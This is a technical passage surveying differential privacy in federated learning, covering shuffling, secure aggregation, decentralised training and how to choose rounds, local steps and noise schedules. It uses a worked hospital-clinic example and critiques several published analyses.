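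Takagi and Liew (2026), in *Analysis of Shuffling Beyond Pure Local Differential Privacy*, point out that general bounds of this kind often show little benefit for moderate numbers of messages, because they have to cover the worst procedure with a given epsilon and delta. Their own analysis starts from the shape of the noise. It summarises each procedure in one number, the shuffle index chi. For many messages and a delta of about 1/K,

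epsilon after shuffling ≈ sqrt(ln K / K) / chi.

If each client reports one number with Gaussian noise much larger than the number's range, chi is the noise's standard deviation divided by the range. Laplace noise with the same standard deviation makes chi 0.71 times as large, so Gaussian noise gives the stronger privacy guarantee after shuffling. To leading order, an observer who sees the shuffled Gaussian messages learns no more than one who sees only their sum.

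This does not carry over to the clinics, because their noise is too small. The theorem requires client-level local DP, which means that any client's message could plausibly have come from any other client. The clinics' noise of 0.086 hides one record out of 500. Two clinics' true updates can be up to 2 apart, which is 23 times the noise in the direction that separates them, so a server that knows roughly what a children's hospital's updates look like could pick out its message from the shuffled pile. To get the theorem's guarantee for whole updates, the clinics would need client-level noise, which is 500 times as large.

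Federated versions of shuffling avoid this by sending smaller messages. In two 2021 papers by Girgis and colleagues, each selected client samples one or a few of its records and sends a compressed and randomised gradient for each, so every message the shuffler mixes depends on a single record. If each of the 100 clinics in a round sent one message per record, the shuffler would mix 50,000 messages.

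Shuffling can remove most of the accuracy gap between local and central DP. For convex losses, Lowy and Razaviyayn used a shuffler to match the rate of a trusted server. With 1,000 clinics that all reply in every round and a model with 10,000 parameters, the privacy term in the excess risk falls from 0.0063 to 0.0002, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the non-convex bound of Lowy, Ghafelebashi and Razaviyayn, a shuffler makes the error 100 times smaller.

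The best-known use of shuffling is in counting rather than training. Feldman and colleagues note that Apple and Google relied on amplification by shuffling in the analytics for Exposure Notifications, their phone system for warning people exposed to Covid-19. In *RAIN* (2026), a recent research system for training, clients send only the sign of each parameter's change, which cuts communication. *RAIN* also limits the damage from corrupted updates, which are harder to exclude when nobody knows who sent them, and reports better accuracy than earlier shuffled schemes.

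If the shuffler cooperates with the server, each message keeps only its local guarantee. That guarantee is weaker if the client added less noise because it relied on shuffling. For example, a client that raised its local epsilon from 1 to 5 because the shuffled guarantee still looked strong would have an epsilon of 5 for every message it sent.

### Showing the server only the sum

Secure aggregation lets a server compute the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any individual update. In the usual design, each pair of clients agrees on a list of random numbers. One client adds the list to its update and the other subtracts it. Each update the server receives looks random, but the random numbers cancel when the server adds up all the updates.

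Clients can then share the work of adding noise. If one record changes, the sum of the clinics' updates changes by at most 0.004, just as that clinic's own update does. The sum therefore needs total noise of 0.086 to cover 20 rounds. Independent noise adds up in variance, so each of the 100 clinics adds

0.086 / sqrt(100) = 0.0086.

Dividing the sum by 100 leaves averaged noise of 0.00086, the same as with a trusted server. *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Heikkilä, 2024) proves this 1/sqrt(K) rule for any noise whose shares add up to the same type of noise. Practical protocols work with whole numbers, so clients often replace Gaussian noise with a discrete equivalent, such as Skellam noise, the difference between two random counts.

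When clients drop out during a round, their masks no longer cancel, so protocols let the remaining clients reconstruct the missing masks from pieces that each client handed out in advance. The noise that the missing clients would have added is also lost. If 20 of the 100 clinics dropped out, the noise in the sum would fall from 0.086 to 0.077, and if this happened in every round, epsilon would rise from 1 to about 1.1. Each clinic could prevent this by adding noise of 0.0096, which is enough if at least 80 clinics finish.

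Clients that collude with the server have the same effect, because they can tell it what noise they added. Heikkilä notes that even a single curious client can subtract its own noise from the published result, so the other clients' noise has to be enough. With K clients, of whom c collude, each honest client must add

0.086 / sqrt(K − c).

One colluder out of 100 raises the noise each honest clinic needs by half a percent, and 50 raise it by 41%, to 0.012. If 99 collude, the last clinic needs the full local noise of 0.086. A dishonest server could cause this alone by filling a round with clients it controls. Secure aggregation therefore also depends on some limit on how many clients in a round are fake.

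If secure aggregation fails completely and the server reads all 20 of a clinic's messages, noise of 0.0086 leaves that clinic with an epsilon of about 10.5. A clinic can limit the harm from such a failure by adding more noise than the protocol requires. With noise of 0.027, its epsilon would be about 0.3 while the protocol works and 2.7 if it fails. The averaged noise would be 0.0027, less than a third of the 0.0086 under local DP.

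### Several local steps under secure aggregation

The calculation so far assumes that a clinic sends one gradient per round. If it takes S local steps and sends their sum, one record can influence every step, so a simple bound makes the sensitivity S times as large. Heikkilä argues that clients can avoid this increase. He imagines that they pause after each local step and publish the sum of their noisy gradients. Each published sum carries every client's noise, and ordinary composition bounds the privacy loss from all S sums. In the real protocol, the server sees only the total of these sums, which cannot reveal more than the separate sums would.

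The argument for Heikkilä's setting appears to have a gap. When a single client trains with noisy steps, the standard analysis assumes that an observer sees each noisy step, so the next step's starting model reveals nothing new. In Heikkilä's setting, the observer sees only sums over clients, but each client continues from its own noisy step. That starting model depends on the protected record, and only the client's small share of the noise masks it.

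One unusual record could push a clinic's model past a point where the gradients of the other 499 records change direction. The clinic's next step could then change by up to 2, but the noise is only meant to hide a change of 0.004. Although real networks rarely behave so abruptly when the learning rate is small, differential privacy has to hold in the worst case. The reduced noise is safe with one local step per round. With several local steps, the proof would also need a limit on how much one record can change the later steps.

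In Heikkilä's experiments, taking several local steps instead of one raised accuracy at the same stated privacy budget. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, taking about 11 steps raised it by about 16 percentage points with ten clients and 20 rounds. The gain was about 4 points both on CIFAR-10, where clients trained only the last layer of an existing network, and on US income data divided by state. The experiments assumed an ideal aggregator and did not run a real protocol. The gains hold at the noise levels used, but the gap in the proof leaves the true epsilon uncertain.

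### Hiding who takes part

Sampling clients gives no amplification against a server that knows whom it picked. If clients decide for themselves, the server need not know in advance who will take part. In the random check-in scheme that Balle, Kairouz and colleagues proposed in 2020, each client offers its update in a random time slot, and the server uses one of the updates offered in each slot. Clients randomise their updates before sending them, so a local guarantee remains even if the server records who checked in and when. The analysis assumes that each client holds one record and that its message satisfies local DP with a delta of zero.

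*Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning*, by Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz, studies Gaussian noise when each client has many records. In each round, every client joins with probability p, and a client that joins uses each of its records with probability q. In the main version, a trusted server adds the noise. The paper tests two ways of dividing about 700,000 images of handwritten characters among clients, both using an average of 70 images per round. The table shows how much noise the server had to add to the sum of the gradients to reach an epsilon of 0.015 and a delta of 0.000001 per round, with a clipping norm of 1.

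| Clients and data | Participation hidden | Participants known | Only record sampling counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,264 clients with 30 images each, p = 0.001, q = 0.1 | 1.065 | 7.65 | 22.4 |
| 697 clients with 1,000 images each, p = 0.1, q = 0.001 | 0.646 | 0.873 | 1.103 |

Hiding participation reduced the noise by a factor of seven in the first setting and by about a quarter in the second. The lower noise improved accuracy in both. In the second setting, record sampling already accounted for most of the noise reduction, because each image had only a one in a thousand chance of being used.

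Participation is hard to hide when a client contributes many records, because the sum then changes noticeably when the client joins. In the paper's calculations, hiding participants gave almost no benefit once a joining client used more than about ten records on average. A clinic that uses all 500 records would be far beyond that point. The main version also gives no local guarantee, because clients send exact gradients and so have no protection against a dishonest server.

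For untrusted servers, Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz suggest that every client add its own noise and that clients sitting out a round send pure noise, so that the server cannot tell who joined. This would fail for the clinics because a true update can have a length of 1, and a server that could guess its direction would easily detect it behind noise of 0.027 per parameter.

Even if the updates stayed hidden, the clinics would gain nothing. With a 10% chance of joining, full amplification would reduce the noise per clinic from 0.086 to 0.027. But the server would have to add up 1,000 noisy messages to collect 100 real updates, which gives averaged noise of

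0.027 × sqrt(1,000) / 100 ≈ 0.0086.

This is the same as when each clinic replies 20 times under its own name, but it takes ten times as many uploads. Hidden participation reduces the noise only if someone other than the server can remove the empty messages.

### Training without a server

In decentralised training, clients pass models directly to one another over a network. *Mitigating Privacy–Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version in which a single model takes a random walk. The client holding the model takes some noisy training steps on its own data, then passes it to a randomly chosen neighbour. The privacy analysis is based on f-differential privacy, which uses the full trade-off between false alarms and missed detections to describe how well an observer could tell two datasets apart. Gaussian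 differential privacy is a special case.

In this design, each client sees the model only when the model reaches it, on average T/N times if T now counts the moves in the walk. More clients therefore mean fewer observations for each. A client's contribution also fades if others add noise before the observer sees the model. For convex losses, the distance between the two bell curves that the observer has to distinguish shrinks in proportion to 1/sqrt(t), where t is the number of moves between the contributor and the observer. Li and colleagues do not prove this for non-convex losses, so neural networks benefit only from the uncertainty about when, or whether, the model reaches the observer.

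For large networks, the bound is loose because it has to allow for observers that the model visits unusually often. If 1,000 clinics each received the model 20 times on average, keeping the risk of an undercount below 0.00001 would mean allowing for about 360 visits. The noise for 360 visits is more than four times the noise for 20.

Li and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with 256 clients holding 64 images each, and compared it with earlier accounting based on Rényi differential privacy. At an epsilon of 5, accuracy on a sparse network rose from 64.7% to 79.2%. About 6 of those 14.5 points came from calculating the model's arrival times exactly, which also improves the older method. On a network that connects every pair of clients, accuracy rose from 81.3% to 86.9%. The experiments set the noise to limit what one particular client could learn about one other. Pairs closer together in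 the network can have a larger epsilon, so the stated epsilon is not guaranteed for every pair.

The guarantee also assumes that clients do not pool what they see. If all the clients did so, they could follow the model from one client to the next, as could someone who intercepted every transfer. Each client's only protection would then be its own noise.

### Noise that cancels between clients

Clients can also add noise that is large in each message but cancels in the average. In the DECOR algorithm, which Li and colleagues also analyse, each pair of neighbours uses a shared secret to generate the same random numbers, which one adds and the other subtracts, as with the masks in secure aggregation. Each client also adds a smaller amount of independent noise, which does not cancel. Each client then averages its model with those of its neighbours.

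If sigma is the independent noise, sigma_c is the noise that each pair shares, and q of the K clients collude, the distance between the observer's two bell curves is

sensitivity × sqrt(1/((K − q) × sigma²) + (1 − 1/(K − q)) / (sigma² + lambda × sigma_c²)).

Lambda measures how well connected the network is. The paper also describes q as the number of clients outside the coalition, but the formula makes sense only if q counts the colluders. Without shared noise, the expression reduces to sensitivity / sigma, the value for ordinary local DP. With a lot of shared noise and no colluders, it approaches sensitivity / (sigma × sqrt(K)), so each client needs only 1/sqrt(K) of the noise that local DP requires.

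Suppose 100 clinics each add independent noise of 0.0086. If every pair shares a secret, lambda is 100, and shared noise of 0.086 per pair brings the guarantee within 1% of the one from secure aggregation. If the clinics form a ring, each sharing secrets with only two others, lambda is about 0.004 and the same guarantee requires shared noise of about 14 per pair. One round of averaging between neighbours cancels only part of that noise, so a sparse network has simpler communication but noisier models during training.

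Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a standard income dataset with 16 clients, connected in a ring and in a grid, for epsilons from 3 to 10. Their accounting gave a better balance of privacy and accuracy than both local DP and the earlier analysis of the same algorithm. If the shared secrets leak, a clinic is protected only by its independent noise, and noise of 0.0086 again gives an epsilon of about 10.5 over 20 replies.

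## How many rounds and local steps should a fixed privacy budget buy?

The clinics plan to train for T = 200 rounds and compute one gradient per reply, and they could change either number. Each extra round moves the model closer to the best parameters but requires every clinic to add more noise to all its replies. A clinic could take several gradient steps between uploads to reduce communication, but the extra steps also use up the privacy budget.

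With Gaussian noise, extra rounds do little harm if the server lowers the learning rate to match. Extra local steps do not reduce the noise, so they mainly help clients that cannot run enough rounds. With Laplace noise, too many rounds always make the model worse, and local steps can reduce the noise.

### Why a best number of rounds exists

A simple loss shows the trade-off. Suppose that the loss is half the squared distance between the model's 10,000 parameters and their best values, that training starts at a distance of 1, that the clinics have similar data and that clipping never shortens a gradient. With a learning rate of eta, the expected squared distance after T rounds is

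a^T + eta² × V × (1 − a^T) / (1 − a), where a = (1 − eta)².

The first term is the optimisation error, the part of the starting distance that remains, and it shrinks with every round. The second term comes from the noise, and V is the expected squared length of the averaged noise. By the square-root law, V grows in proportion to T. For the clinics, V is 0.0037 × T, or 0.74 for 200 rounds.

| Rounds (T) | Replies per clinic | Error, learning rate 0.1 | Error, learning rate 3.5/T |
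|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.0080 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.0076 | 0.0074 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.019 | 0.0074 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.039 | 0.0074 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.19 | 0.0074 |

With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, the total error is lowest at about 33 rounds. After 10 rounds the model is still far from the optimum. After 200 rounds the optimisation error has vanished, but V is six times as large as after 33 rounds and the total error is five times as large.

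With a learning rate of 3.5/T, the error settles at a floor as the number of rounds T grows. Doubling T doubles V, but it also halves the learning rate, which halves the share of V that ends up in the model, so the two changes cancel.

Laplace noise under basic composition has no such floor, because V grows with T². A learning rate proportional to 1/T cancels only one factor of T, and a rate that falls faster stops the model before it reaches the optimum.

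The effect of the noise also depends on the shape of the loss. In the example, the loss curves upwards in every direction, so each step pulls the model back towards the optimum and removes some of the earlier noise. Where a loss is flat, nothing pulls the model back and the noise from every round accumulates. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 200 rounds, the noise would add 1.5 to the error if the loss were flat in every direction, compared with 0.039 in the example.

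### Bounds that grow and bounds that level off

Published bounds also differ by type of noise. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, analysed Federated Averaging for strongly convex losses, with a learning rate inversely proportional to the number of steps taken. With Laplace noise, their error bound grows without limit as training continues. With Gaussian noise and a fixed number of local steps, it approaches a constant, as does the bound of Zhou and colleagues for FedSGD.

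Their experiments showed both patterns. For Laplace noise, they trained a linear regression with 11 parameters on loan records divided among 5,000 clients, with 500 clients per round and one local step. The best number of rounds was 10 at an epsilon of 1, and 30 at epsilons of 3 and 5. At an epsilon of 1, the loss was 27.4 after 10 rounds and 1,963 at the worst number of rounds tested. Without noise, it was 22.6. For Gaussian noise, they trained a neural network with 214,590 parameters on FEMNIST, and its accuracy levelled off as the total number of local steps rose to 500.

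More rounds cannot reduce the error below the lower bound that Lowy and Razaviyayn proved for convex losses, so researchers have tried to reach that bound in fewer rounds. Lowy and Razaviyayn used an accelerated method, in which each step builds on the direction of earlier ones, to reach the best error on the clients' own records in fewer rounds than previous algorithms. For smooth losses, the number of rounds that Gao and colleagues need matches the lower bound for training without privacy. Auddy and colleagues report that their FedHybrid method matches FedSGD's accuracy in fewer rounds.

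### Shortening a training run while it is under way

The UDP algorithm of Wei and colleagues has a bound of the growing kind. It assumes a convex loss that rises at least at a minimum rate away from its optimum, and a fixed learning rate. For clients with equal budgets, the expected gap between the final loss and the best possible loss is at most

A^T × D + (1 − A^T) × [k₀ × K × T × ln(1/delta) / (N × epsilon²) + k₁ × (N − K) / (K × (N − 1))].

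Here D is the initial gap, and A is a number below 1 that depends on the learning rate and the curvature of the loss. The constant k₀ grows with the squared sensitivity, and k₁ with the differences between clients' data. The printed theorem has another factor of N in the last term, which is missing from the paper's later proof. As T increases, the first term vanishes and the noise term grows in proportion to T. The noise term's dependence on K and d is wrong, but its dependence on T is right for a fixed learning rate.

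Wei and colleagues prove that a best T exists when the number of clients is large enough, but they note that nobody can calculate it in advance because it depends on unknown properties of the loss. Searching for it by training with many values of T uses the patients' records again in every trial. Ten full trials at an epsilon of 1 each would bring the total epsilon above 3.

Their alternative, communication-rounds discounting, starts with a generous T and shortens it during a single run:

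1. The server announces T, and each client sets its noise for that many rounds.
2. After every round, all the clients test the new model on their own test records and upload the test loss.
3. If the loss has fallen by less than 0.001 since the previous round, the server shortens the rest of the run. After t completed rounds, the new T is beta × (T − t), rounded down, plus t. The discount factor beta is below 1, typically 0.9.
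4. Each client spreads its remaining privacy allowance evenly over the remaining rounds.

The last step uses the rule that the sum of 1/variance cannot exceed a fixed allowance. The new noise is

sqrt((T − t) / (B − sum of 1/sigma² over the first t rounds)),

where B = epsilon² / (2 × (K/N) × sensitivity² × ln(1/delta)).

For the clinics, B is about 27,140. This is ten times a clinic's own allowance of 2,714, because UDP counts all 200 rounds and assumes that the clinic replies in a tenth of them. The initial noise is sqrt(200 / 27,140), or 0.086. Suppose that the loss stops improving after 100 rounds, when the clinics have used half of B. The server cuts the remaining rounds from 100 to 90, so T becomes 190. The new noise is

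sqrt(90 / 13,570) ≈ 0.081.

One cut therefore lowers the noise by about 5%. If the loss then stalled after every round, the cuts would compound, and training would end after 119 rounds with noise of only 0.022 in the last one.

The falling noise makes UDP's assumption about participation more dangerous. A clinic's privacy budget allows its replies a total 1/variance of 2,714, and a single reply with noise of 0.022 uses about 2,110 of that. If the server picked a clinic that had already sent ten replies with noise of 0.086, the clinic's epsilon would rise to about 1.13. If it picked the same clinic in each of the last three rounds, epsilon would reach about 1.5. A clinic can prevent this by capping its total 1/variance instead of its number of replies.

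Wei and colleagues tested the method with 50 clients, of which either 30 or all 50 replied in each round. On MNIST, with 800 images per client, discounting from 200 rounds brought the loss close to that of the best T found by search. At large epsilons it did better than the search, probably because the search keeps the noise constant while discounting lowers it towards the end. It also beat both UDP with a fixed 200 rounds and a schedule that lowers the noise linearly until the budget runs out. It beat these two on CIFAR-10 as well, and on MNIST with images divided unevenly among the clients.

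Discounting still needed a good first guess, because among starting values between 150 and 300 rounds, those closer to the best T gave a lower loss. The best discount factor tested was 0.8, and larger factors used more rounds. The privacy settings were loose. Delta was 0.001, close to 1/n for 800 images, and the CIFAR-10 and uneven-data tests used epsilons from 4 to 20, so the results are weak evidence about an epsilon of 1.

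### The unprotected test loss

The privacy theorem for UDP covers the noisy parameters but not the test loss, which each client uploads without noise. Record-level local DP, as Lowy and colleagues define it, has to cover every message a client sends.

If a clinic keeps its test records separate from its training records, the training records stay protected, because the model it tests depends on them only through noisy replies, but the test records have no protection. An observer who knew 99 of a clinic's 100 test records could subtract their share of the loss and learn how well the model predicts for the remaining patient after every round. The experiments also set the clipping norm from the median length of the unclipped parameters, which also comes from private data.

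Adding noise to each clinic's test result would stop the trigger from working. Suppose each clinic uploads the share of 100 test records that the model gets wrong, which one record can change by at most 0.01. To cover 200 uploads at an epsilon of 1, the clinic has to add noise of 0.68. Averaging over 1,000 clinics reduces this to 0.021, about 20 times the threshold of 0.001. Testing every 20 rounds would reduce it to 0.005, still about five times the threshold. Setting aside 100 of a clinic's 500 records for testing would also raise the noise in its training replies by a quarter. A public test set avoids both problems.

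### Several local steps per upload

A client that takes S local steps before each upload can add noise at every step or once per upload. Suppose each clinic takes 20 gradient steps in total, with a learning rate of 1. The table shows the total noise per parameter across a clinic's uploads for different ways of grouping the steps.

| How the clinic adds noise | 20 uploads of 1 step | 4 uploads of 5 steps | 1 upload of 20 steps |
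|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, at every step | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Gaussian, once per upload | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Laplace, at every step | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Laplace, once per upload | 51 | 23 | 11 |
| Gaussian, once per upload, whole update clipped to length 1 | 192 | 38 | 9.6 |

When the clinic adds noise at every step, each step uses up privacy budget whether or not an upload follows it, so grouping steps into uploads makes no difference. When it adds Gaussian noise once per upload, an update made of five steps can change five times as much as a single-step update, which exactly offsets the benefit of sending fewer uploads. Adding noise at every step is also safer because ordinary composition covers it, whereas the once-per-upload figures ignore the effect that a changed record has on later local steps.

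Under basic composition, each upload needs the same amount of Laplace noise in all three groupings, since fewer uploads leave a larger share of epsilon for each. Fewer uploads therefore add less noise in total.

The last row describes the local version of DP-FedAvg, in which the client takes several steps, clips the total change to length C and adds noise once (*Accelerating Differentially Private Federated Learning via Adaptive Extrapolation*, 2025). The sensitivity is 2C for any number of steps, so extra steps add no noise. This helps only while the longer update still fits within the clipping norm. The figures in this row are large because the method provides client-level protection.

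### Why four studies disagree

The bound of Fu and colleagues applies to noise added once per upload. If a run contains I local steps in total, their error bound for Laplace noise has the form

S²/I + I/S,

leaving out constants. The first term reflects the clients' models drifting apart between uploads, and the second reflects the noise. The bound is smallest when S is proportional to I^(2/3). The error then grows as I^(1/3), much more slowly than with one local step, when it grows in proportion to I. In a test at an epsilon of 3 with up to 120 steps, this rule gave the lowest loss of the five they compared. For 120 steps it means 24 steps in each of five rounds.

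In other tests on the loan data, they fixed the total at 120 steps and varied S, the number of local steps per round. The best S was 12 at an epsilon of 1, 3 at an epsilon of 3, and 2 at an epsilon of 5. Without noise, one step was best. At an epsilon of 1, 10 rounds of 12 steps gave a loss of 40.4. But in their test of different round counts, 10 rounds with a single local step gave a loss of 27.4. One-step training with a well-chosen T also did better at the other two epsilons. Extra local steps looked valuable partly because the total was fixed at 120 steps, far more than such a small budget could support.

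With Gaussian noise on FEMNIST and a fixed total of 240 steps, the best S was 24 at an epsilon of 10, and 12 at epsilons of 20 and 30. Accuracy at an epsilon of 10 was 46.6% with the best split and 5.1% with the worst. The noise formula doesn't predict this gap, because the total noise is the same for every split. Perhaps a neural network recovers better from a few large disturbances than from many small ones, but this was not tested.

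*Balancing Privacy and Performance for Private Federated Learning Algorithms* (2023) proves an optimal split for the design that clips the whole update. In its algorithm, DP-ScaffNew, the clients take a gradient step in every iteration and then upload with probability p, so they take 1/p local steps per round on average. A correction term keeps their models from drifting apart. For strongly convex losses, the error bound is smallest when

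1/p = sqrt(L/c),

where L and c are the largest and smallest curvature of the loss. A loss that curves 100 times as strongly in one direction as in another calls for 10 local steps. The split does not depend on epsilon, but the number of iterations does. In this example, doubling epsilon adds about 138 iterations, or 14 rounds. The proof assumes that clipping never shortens an update, and its noise term leaves out the number of parameters, so its best T is too high for large models.

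The experiments used three to six clients and five datasets, including brain scans and eye images. As epsilon fell, the best number of local steps rose and the best total number of iterations fell. The theorem does not predict the rise in local steps. A likely cause is that the noise depends on the clipping norm, which was 10 or more, while the update from one small step is much shorter. Taking more steps lengthens the update without adding noise.

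With the best number of local steps and epsilons of 0.5 to 3.3, accuracy on some datasets nearly matched that of training without privacy. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of privacy, which requires hiding a client's whole dataset. With a clipping norm of 10 and six clients, the noise after averaging would have to be about 10 per parameter, even if each client replied only once at an epsilon of 3.3, while the whole update has a length of at most 10. The noise in the experiments was therefore probably much smaller than the stated guarantee requires.

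Bhaskar, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Strategies for Federated Learning Maintaining Client Privacy*, conclude the opposite, that one local epoch per round is best. Their clients add noise at every step and train for 20 epochs in total, so uploading more often uses no more of the privacy budget and lets the server average away some of the noise sooner. With ten clients and an epsilon of 1.2, a small network on MNIST reached 91.3% accuracy with 20 rounds of one epoch and 13.2% with one round of 20 epochs.

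Noise caused only part of the loss. Without privacy, the same change lowered accuracy from 98.2% to 9.7%, so much of the loss came from averaging networks that had trained apart for too long. One exception was a linear classifier on precomputed image features, which often did slightly better with two or more epochs per round. The proof is weaker evidence than the experiments. Its bound on the damage from noise and clipping in a single round is proportional to the number of local epochs. But when the total number of epochs is fixed, the number of rounds falls in the same proportion, so the bound for the whole run is the same however the epochs are divided among rounds.

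Ling, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *ALI-DPFL*, explain when each answer applies. Their clients also add noise at every step, but the designer faces two limits: the privacy budget allows a certain number of local steps, and the network allows a certain number of rounds. If the clients can afford a round for every step, one local step is best. If they cannot, the server calculates S before each round from

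S² = 1 + (4/c² + 3C² + 2 × G × I × c + V₁) / ((2 + 1/I) × (C² + V₁)),

where G measures how much clients' data differ and V₁ is the squared length of the noise in one client's local step. If the clinics had the simple loss from the first example and similar data, S would be about 1.2, so they should still take one step. With G = 10, the paper's default for uneven data, it would be about 2.

In one set of experiments, ten clients trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the limit on rounds was half the limit on local steps, two or three steps per round usually worked best. When it was a fifth, three to five usually did. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 158 rounds and a privacy budget that allowed 775 steps, accuracy was 47.2% with one step per round, 53.1% with five and 48.3% with ten.

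This comparison is unfair to one-step training. All the clients used noise set for 775 steps, but with one step per round they took only 158. Under the square-root law, they could have reduced the noise by a factor of up to about 2.2 and stayed within the same budget.

The adaptive rule adds little. Its accuracy was mostly within a point of the best fixed S. When rounds were plentiful, the rule always chose one step, which made it the same algorithm as fixed S = 1, yet it scored higher in all 18 comparisons, by up to half a point. Gains of that size are therefore not evidence that adapting S helps. The rule also needs the curvature, which the server estimates from each client's exact gradients. The privacy proof covers only the noisy training steps, not those gradients.

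The number of local steps can also change during training. *Asynchronous Federated Learning with Reduced Number of Rounds and with Differential Privacy* (2020) recommends starting with short rounds and a large learning rate, then lengthening the rounds and lowering the rate. It proves that, for a given privacy budget, total added noise falls when the rounds lengthen faster.

### Choosing T and the local steps before training

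The clinics can settle both numbers without using any patient's data:

1. **Fix the noise.** Use Gaussian noise, add it at every gradient step and track it with a tight accountant. The noise then depends only on the total number of steps a client takes.
2. **Find the limit on rounds.** Work out how many uploads each client can afford.
3. **Simulate the training.** Take a public or synthetic dataset that resembles the clients' data and train with several values of T. In each run, add the averaged noise that the clients would produce. With one step per reply, this is 0.0033 per parameter for 30 rounds, 0.0086 for 200 and 0.019 for 1,000. Tune the learning rate separately for each T, because a rate that suits 30 rounds can make 200 look worse than it is.
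4. **Choose T.** Pick the smallest value beyond which accuracy stops improving, and adjust it so that KT/N is a whole number.
5. **Add local steps only if T exceeds the limit.** In that case, train for as many rounds as the clients can afford and try two to five local steps. Recalculate the noise for the number of steps that each client will actually take, and keep one step if it does as well.
6. **Commit to the plan.** Fix T, S and the learning rate, and give every client a limit on its replies. If the run might end early, use public data to decide when.

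For the simple loss, this procedure would choose about 30 rounds. Each clinic would reply three times with noise of 0.033, and the learning rate would be about 0.12. A neural network would probably need more rounds because its loss is much less regular. The clinics should focus their effort on the simulation, because repeating the real training run with the same settings would raise epsilon from 1 to about 1.4.

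## Can the noise be spread unevenly over rounds, layers and clients?

So far every clinic has added the same noise, 0.086, to every parameter of every reply. Differential privacy limits only the total privacy loss, so a clinic can add less noise where noise does the most harm and more elsewhere. At a fixed privacy budget, the gains are usually small. Several papers report much larger gains, but most of them compare methods whose total budgets differ, or count noise that an observer can subtract.

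### A schedule for 20 replies

A clinic's budget fixes the sum of 1/variance over its replies. Suppose that its first ten replies carry twice as much noise as its last ten. If the late noise is s, then

10/(2s)² + 10/s² = 20/0.086²,

so s is 0.79 times the even level, or 0.068, and the early noise is 1.58 times that level, or 0.136. The last ten replies use 80% of the allowance.

Whether this helps depends on how much of the early noise remains at the end of training. The table shows the expected squared distance from the best parameters when the schedule is applied to the simple loss from the previous section, with 10,000 parameters, 200 rounds and the same total budget throughout.

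| Learning rate | Even noise | Early noise twice the late noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in every round | 0.039 | 0.024 |
| 0.0175 in every round | 0.0074 | 0.0053 |
| 1, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on | 0.0037 | 0.0058 |

With a constant learning rate, each step removes part of the noise from earlier rounds. Noise added late therefore harms the final model most, and moving noise to the early rounds helps. With the falling rate, the final model is the plain average of 200 noisy estimates, so every round's noise counts equally and the same noise level in every round is best. For this loss, no combination of learning rates and noise levels gets noticeably below 0.0037, so an uneven schedule only compensates for a learning rate that stays too high.

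A neural network may not tolerate a learning rate that starts so high, in which case a noise schedule could help more. But where the loss is flat, this schedule adds 56% more total variance than spreading the noise evenly.

### Decaying noise in practice

*LaDP-FL* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2026) compares two published schedules of decaying noise with fixed noise and with its own layer-wise method. The comparison uses ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. The server picked 10 of 100 clients in each of 400 rounds, so each client took part in about 40. In the table, Time-Varying DP and DPA LDP reduce the noise exponentially over the rounds, and Sensitive DP resets the noise using an estimate of the sensitivity.

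| Method | Accuracy at epsilon 0.2 per round | At 0.3 | At 0.4 | At 0.5 | Reported cumulative epsilon, compared with fixed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise | 58.4% | 58.6% | 60.7% | 70.6% | – |
| Time-Varying DP | 63.7% | 62.5% | 66.8% | 78.5% | 57% higher |
| DPA LDP | 66.5% | 73.8% | 77.9% | 79.4% | 26% higher |
| Sensitive DP | 64.4% | 67.6% | 69.7% | 84.7% | 51% lower |
| LaDP-FL | 77.8% | 82.3% | 87.1% | 90.1% | 63% lower |

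Both decaying schedules scored higher than fixed noise, but they also used more of the total privacy budget. The paper understates this excess because it adds up epsilons, while the privacy loss under Gaussian noise grows with the square of each reply's epsilon. Raising the per-round epsilon from 0.4 to 0.5 improved the fixed-noise method by 10 points, so weaker privacy could account for much of the gain from decay.

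The results do not show how much the decay itself contributed, because other differences between the methods also affected accuracy. AdapLDP, another method in the comparison, used about as much noise as the fixed-noise method and had the same cumulative epsilon, yet its accuracy was 74–88%.

### When the schedule depends on the records

A noise schedule can reveal information about patients if a clinic adjusts it in response to their records, but not if the clinics fix it before training. Suppose a clinic raised its noise whenever an unusual patient produced a long gradient. The server could measure the noise level of a message with 10,000 parameters to within about 1%, and nothing would protect that information, so the server would learn that such a patient exists.

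A clinic can safely adapt its schedule to public data or to the global models it receives, as long as it caps its total 1/variance. If the schedule depends on anything else computed from the records, the clinic has to add noise to that quantity too and count that quantity against its privacy budget.

### Clipping norms that follow the gradients

Adaptive clipping changes the clipping threshold C during training. The privacy loss from a reply depends only on the ratio of sensitivity to noise, so a clinic that halves C can also halve its noise without increasing the privacy loss. This helps if most gradients are much shorter than C.

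The clinics could choose C privately with only a small increase in the noise on the gradients. With each reply, a clinic reports the share of its gradients longer than C. One record changes that share by at most 1/500, or 0.002. If the clinic reserves 5% of its privacy allowance for the 20 reports, each report needs noise of 0.19. Averaging over 100 clinics reduces this to 0.019, so the server can estimate the share to within about two percentage points and raise or lower C for the next round. Reserving the 5% raises the noise on the gradients by less than 3%, from 0.086 to 0.088.

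Methods that skip this step have an unfair advantage in comparisons. Sensitive DP bases its noise on an estimate of the sensitivity, but the privacy guarantee requires a limit that no record can exceed. Sensitive DP's accuracy at a stated epsilon is therefore weak evidence for adaptive clipping.

### Leaving some layers without noise

A neural network consists of layers, each with its own block of parameters. In LaDP-FL, each client treats the layers of its update separately:

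1. It trains for two epochs and clips its gradients.
2. It measures the length of each layer's weights. Layers shorter than a threshold get no noise.
3. For every other layer, it converts the local and the global weights into probability distributions and computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It caps the result at a limit B.
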